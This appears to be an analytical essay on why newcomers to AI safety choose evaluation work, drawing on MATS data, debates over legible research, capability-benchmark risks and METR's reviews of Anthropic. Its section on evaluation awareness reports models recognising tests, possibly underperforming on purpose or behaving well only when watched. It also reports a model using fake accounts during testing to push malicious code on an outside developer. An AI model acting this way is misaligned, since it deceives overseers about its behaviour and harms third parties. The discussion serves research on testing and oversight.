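Newcomers may have chosen evaluations for their impact, believing the results would help reduce the dangers of AI, or for their ease of entry, since they could begin without a mentor, a research degree or much money. Many would have given both reasons. The explanations differ in how newcomers would react if one reason disappeared.

| Situation | If impact mattered most | If ease of entry mattered most |
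| --- | --- | --- |
| The work becomes harder to enter | Newcomers train for longer and keep applying | Newcomers move to an easier area |
| People come to doubt its impact | Newcomers leave or measure something else | Most newcomers stay |
| Newcomers choose what to measure | They pick abilities that could cause serious harm | They pick whatever they can measure quickly |
| Newcomers gain experience | They stay as long as they think the work helps | They move on once harder work opens up to them |

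The year 2026 should have tested whether evaluations appealed because of their impact or their ease of entry. Agentic tests had become expensive, and employers wanted more experience. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were getting harder to measure. Doubts about the impact of evaluations were also growing. Even so, more applicants to MATS's summer 2026 programme chose a stream on dangerous capabilities than chose interpretability or control and oversight.

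That seems to support the impact explanation, but too much changed at once to be sure. MATS pays for its fellows' computing, so higher costs would not have put applicants off. Coding agents made small projects easier, while large ones became harder. Politicians were taking more interest in testing, which gave newcomers a new reason to think it mattered. Also, the figures for earlier cohorts count only people who got places, so they can't show whether interest rose or fell.

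The topics newcomers chose to measure are also mixed evidence. Many applied to work on dangerous capabilities, but DarkBench measures manipulation and MORU measures compassion, and company policies mostly set no thresholds for either.

### How ease of entry adds to impact

Suppose a newcomer is choosing between two research areas. The newcomer has a 40% chance of making a successful contribution worth 1 unit in the easier area and a 10% chance of making one worth 2 units in the harder area.

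expected contribution = value of the work × chance of contributing

The expected impact is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 in the easier area and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in the harder one. A newcomer who cares only about impact should therefore choose the easier area, even though each success there is worth half as much. The harder area would be better only if the chance of contributing to it rose above 20%.

This calculation ignores the possibility that someone else would have done the same work anyway, in which case the newcomer has added nothing. The expected contribution therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that nobody else would have done the work. If that chance is 50% in the easier area and 100% in the harder one, both areas have an expected contribution of 0.2. If it is only 30% in the easier area, the expected contribution there falls to 0.12, and the harder area is the better choice.

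MATS could plausibly have replaced a fellow who declined a place. In winter 2023-24 it turned away about 85% of applicants, and Rocket and colleagues described those who had just missed out as "generally quite talented". If a fellow had a 40% chance of contributing and the replacement would have had a 35% chance, the fellow's acceptance raised the chance of a contribution by only five percentage points. Someone working on an independent project is harder to replace because no other applicants are waiting to take it over, although two people may still build much the same benchmark.

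The value of a newcomer's evaluation work also depends on what they would have done otherwise. When MATS asked that winter's fellows about this, 24% expected that they would have done alignment research alone without a mentor, and 21% that they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. For someone in the second group, the alternative to evaluations may have been no safety work at all, in which case even a small contribution was a gain.

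A first project can also help with later ones. MATS expected to do more good through its fellows' later careers than through their research during the programme. If a year of evaluations raised the newcomer's chance of contributing to the harder area from 10% to 25%, moving there would be worth 0.5 units, more than staying. That gain depends on people moving, and in Ryan Kidd's experience, fellows usually wanted to continue what they had started.

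The value estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody knows how much a typical success in agent foundations is worth compared with one in evaluations, and a person who thinks it is worth 10 times as much should choose agent foundations even with a 10% chance of succeeding. It is also easy to overestimate the chance of contributing in evaluations, because a newcomer may be almost certain to finish a benchmark and still have only a small chance of measuring something that matters.

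Ease of entry is a good reason to choose evaluations only if it raises a newcomer's chance of doing useful work. If it just raises the chance of having results to present, it helps the newcomer's career more than it helps AI safety.

### How evaluations compared with other areas

The table compares the four areas on the advantages people cited when recommending evaluations. The entries on costs and engineering follow from the evidence discussed earlier. Those on policy are rougher judgements, particularly for scalable oversight.

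| Area | Cost of a first project | Speed and clarity of results | Link to policy | Fit with engineering skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | A few dollars for a question set | A first number within a day, which outsiders can read | Strong, because company policies and some laws require tests | Strong |
| Interpretability | Little, on small open models | Often quick, but outsiders need more explanation | Weak, because few rules depend on it | Moderate, with more machine learning and maths |
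| Scalable oversight | A few dollars for prompting, hundreds for small training runs | Fairly quick, often a score | Indirect, through general duties to control models | Moderate, with more machine learning |
| Agent foundations | Almost nothing | Slow, and few people can judge them | Very weak | Weak, because the work is mostly maths |

Of the four attractions, evaluations do best on all but cost, where agent foundations is cheaper. If these attractions had determined which area researchers chose, evaluations should have been the most popular. Yet in winter 2023-24, shortly after the Bletchley summit, 44% of MATS fellows worked on interpretability and only 18% on evaluations or demonstrations.

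That result counts against the policy link as the main attraction, at least for that cohort, but not against impact in general, since someone might expect interpretability to reveal whether a model is deceiving people and consider that more valuable than any test of behaviour. The result also fits poorly with the ease-of-entry explanation, because ARENA's participants thought learning interpretability alone would take them about twice as long as learning evaluations.

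Part of the answer is that interpretability had more places, including 10 with Neel Nanda. Another part may be enjoyment, which is separate from both impact and ease of entry, since interpretability was also the clear favourite among ARENA's participants.

Interpretability has since moved closer to evaluations. *balancing rigor and utility* describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from reverse-engineering networks for its own sake. The team now prefers proxy tasks, which it uses to check whether a technique helps with a concrete safety problem. These tasks should give newcomers quicker and clearer results, but evaluators know well that a team working hard to improve a proxy may neglect what the proxy stands for.

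### Did the field drift towards legible work?

MATS's staff and readers argued about this in 2023, in the comments on Rocket and colleagues' report on the summer programme. About a third of the programme's projects were on evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. One commenter thought this mix partly confirmed a worry that the field was concentrating too much on projects with clear feedback and legible results, and that more speculative and neglected research would suffer. The commenter called this "Goodhart-ing", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

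Kidd disagreed. MATS mainly supported "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on AI systems built with roughly today's methods, so he thought most of its projects should be of that kind. He argued that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. MATS also backed speculative research because it might change how the field thinks and was a hedge in case the main approaches failed.

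He also listed neglected work that the summer programme had supported, including agent foundations, research on cooperation between AI systems, and activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it as it runs. He said MATS was looking for other funders so it could support more speculative work.

Another participant asked what shares the commenter would expect without any Goodharting, since a third for evaluations and a fifth for mechanistic interpretability didn't seem high for such valuable areas. The commenter wasn't confident but suggested half those shares or less, especially for evaluations, which would mean at most about 17% and 10%. The commenter then asked whether it seemed reasonable for the two areas to take more than half of an ideal portfolio. The exchange didn't settle this, which was the main disagreement.

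In the next cohort, 18% of fellows worked on evaluations, close to the commenter's figure. But 52% of the closing presentations featured interpretability, so the difference doesn't seem to have gone mainly to speculative research.

Kidd had a good point about feedback, but evaluators get quick feedback only on the score, not on whether the score has anything to do with danger. In a separate discussion about AI safety companies, one person argued that a good test of autonomy achieves nothing if no developer adopts it, so its maker should learn what developers want. Another replied that a satisfied customer shows only that the test solved the customer's immediate problem, which may have little to do with safety.

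The exchange is relevant to newcomers' motives mainly because it shows that an influential programme regarded fast feedback as a source of impact. A newcomer who had adopted that view could choose evaluation work because it was quick and sincerely believe they had chosen it for its impact.

### Could capability tests help developers build stronger models?

Declan McKenna, the iOS engineer who added MORU to Inspect Evals, stayed at the EA Hotel, which houses people working on projects like his. A few of the AI safety people there thought evaluations did harm and told him that most advance capabilities more than safety. They argued that a benchmark for advanced maths, for example, gives developers a target and a way to see which changes to a model help. McKenna felt too inexperienced to hold a strong view and encouraged them to publish their argument so that others could test it.

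Jay of Inspect Evals, who had reviewed McKenna's code, thought they had a point. He suggested that anyone publishing an evaluation should ask whether they would be happy for the leading AI companies to train their models to score well on it. For advanced maths the answer might be no, and the author would have to weigh the harm against what people would learn from the test. For moral reasoning, the author might want companies to train their models this way.

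Jay's question is a useful filter that a newcomer can apply before writing any code. It favours tests of a model's tendencies over tests of its abilities. But it assumes that a model trained on a good benchmark becomes better in the way the benchmark's designers intended. Apollo Research warns that evaluations are especially prone to Goodhart's law. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. A developer could raise a model's MORU score without making it any more compassionate, which would make the benchmark less useful for measuring compassion.

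*measuring is not enough anymore* raises a problem that Jay's question doesn't cover. Its author had made one of the tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. METR's chart shows AI agents completing longer and longer tasks, and it became perhaps the best-known result in AI safety. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, cited METR's measurements and called the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on. The author thinks the chart probably brought more investment into AI, which would speed up progress even if no developer trained on METR's tasks.

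The essay compares METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat that trend as a schedule they had to meet, and AI companies might do the same with METR's trend. One counter-argument in the essay is that the chart also seems to inform governments, which probably care more about their citizens than AI companies do.

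A commenter replied that METR published the chart only in March 2025, so it can't have influenced earlier models. That is correct, but it doesn't apply to the period since. The commenter also thought the trend was closer to a law of physics than to Moore's law, because progress depends on computing power and technical discoveries. The harm is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the essay's examples of investors citing the chart don't show that any of them would otherwise have invested less.

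The objection also applies to only part of the field. The author still admires most of METR's work, including its tests of how well people can monitor a model, because such tests imply something about how developers should build AI. A newcomer persuaded by the objection could therefore stay in evaluations and measure different things.

### Does measuring a danger reduce it?

Measuring a model doesn't by itself make it safer, as even Apollo Research tells beginners, and some people would rather work on safeguards. One researcher who moved from technical work into policy argued that evaluations might do more harm than good, because they take up talent and let companies look responsible. He said they had never blocked, delayed or constrained a release. The stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are at least a partial counterexample, though Anthropic imposed them on itself.

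In a 2026 debate about frontier safety policies, one participant argued that the plan of tying precautions to test results had failed, and that the people who went to METR and Apollo Research should have spent the time persuading governments to slow AI down directly. An opponent answered that testing for dangers and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave and had influenced laws in California and Europe. He saw far less progress from campaigns to slow AI down.

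Beth Barnes, METR's founder, argued that evaluations are useful for reasons that don't depend on company promises. She wants to keep the world from being surprised by a catastrophe, and thinks an independent group of experts can counterbalance AI companies. If governments become more willing to act, METR could help them respond sensibly. It can also find faults in a company's safeguards and make sure people hear about warning incidents.

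Her case is reasonable but hard to check, because nobody can observe how surprised governments would have been without METR. It also applies better to an established organisation than to a newcomer. A government in a crisis is likely to consult METR, but much less likely to consult someone who built a benchmark in a weekend.

### What if a model recognises the test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, cast more doubt on evaluation results as models improved. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only during the test, or behave badly because it treats the test as a simulation without consequences. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform.

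Researchers had strong evidence by 2025 that models could tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. That year Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on some scheming tests.

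Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models and more varied conversations. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They gave each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model was the best at spotting tests.

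This ability is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that models consistently rated conversations written by Claude as more like ordinary use than those written by GPT or Gemini. Which model wrote the ordinary conversations explained about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change how the models ranked. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model.

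Their results show that models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often models consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies that make the problem look less severe. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at only one of them.

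In a more worrying experiment in 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could make it behave during tests as it did with real users only by changing its internal activity, which an outsider using an API can't do. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

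Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities while UK AISI was testing it, and used them to press a software developer outside the test to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about why. Better training would be good news, but if the newer models had merely recognised the evaluation, nobody would have learned how they behave outside one.

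Evaluation awareness undermines some tests more than others. A model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A good score on a test of honesty or obedience is much harder to trust, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Tests of such tendencies are among the cheapest to run, so the work newcomers could most easily afford is also among the most affected by this problem.

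The problem has also created work that newcomers can do. Li and colleagues worked at LASR Labs, a London research programme for people entering AI safety, together with researchers from UK AISI. Their software works with any evaluation that runs in Inspect and needs only API access. A newcomer who worries that models can tell when they are being tested can therefore stay in the field and work on the problem by measuring how obvious a particular test is.

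### What outside evaluators could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show what experienced evaluators could and couldn't establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. It listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

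In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

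The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the models or the company's records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR got much more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much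 of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

METR could check a developer's argument, disagree with it in public and say how confident it was, but it could not rule out misalignment. Greater access gave it better evidence but left readers less able to check its reasoning, because they couldn't see most of that evidence. Cotra argues that limited access is not the only problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

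Reviews can have practical effects. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of an earlier report after METR reviewed it in the spring. But a reviewer's agreement that risk is low may not hold for long if it is based on models' limited abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and models have become far more capable since.

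The methods are so immature that a newcomer's good idea could matter a great deal, and METR had hired Nikola Jurkovic, one of the October reviewers, straight from an undergraduate degree. But the reviewers mostly contributed by judging a long, complicated argument, which is much harder to learn than running a benchmark.

### What people said about their own choices

No study isolates newcomers' reasons for choosing evaluations. MATS asked mentors how strongly fellows wanted to reduce the risks of AI, but a fellow could have that motive in any research area. The other evidence is a handful of personal accounts and some recollections of other people's reasons.

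McKenna considered impact and fit separately. He was torn about impact because benchmarks of compassion seemed to him a great way to influence how models behave, but the capabilities objection bothered him. He was clearer about fit. The work suited his experience, he enjoyed it more than anything else he had tried during his career break, and he thought he had a better chance of getting a job in it than in the alternatives. He called it a strong contender and considered doing more. For him, the work's impact had to be plausible, and ease of entry explained much of its remaining appeal.

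*measuring is not enough anymore* describes how its author became "less proud" of having worked on capability evaluations after seeing how investors used METR's chart. It urges evaluators to move towards work that pushes AI development in a safer direction. The impact explanation predicts this reaction.

Another researcher left METR in 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, mainly to work on interpretability, and returned in August 2024. The researcher came to see leaving as a mistake, though a reasonable one at the time, because the interpretability ideas were weaker than they had seemed and METR had offered more resources and scope than the researcher had appreciated. This person could do both kinds of work, so ease of entry can't explain much of the decision to return.

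In the 2026 debate about safety policies, the participant who thought the plan had failed had assessed grants for METR and Apollo Research and talked to many people who were thinking of joining them. In those conversations, he recalled, the hope that test results would trigger precautions had seemed central. His opponent answered that interest in evaluations had begun before those policies and never depended on them alone. The recollection is useful because it covers many people, but he was arguing that they had chosen badly, and they were considering jobs at the best-known organisations. Someone choosing a weekend project might have had much simpler reasons.

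Recruiters appealed to both motives at once. Apollo Research's guide has a section called "Why work on evals?", which says that evals lead to better decisions and that the work is easy to start. *Reflections on AISI*, an insider's account of UK AISI, tells people early in their careers that there are few better places to "have it all", with a public mission, advanced technical work and excellent mentors. Someone who joined after reading either text might not know which part had persuaded them.

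These accounts probably overstate the role of impact. People who write about their careers on AI safety forums tend to care about impact and know that their readers do too. Someone who chose evaluations because a project fitted into a free weekend has little reason to write about it, and someone who tried a project and lost interest has even less.
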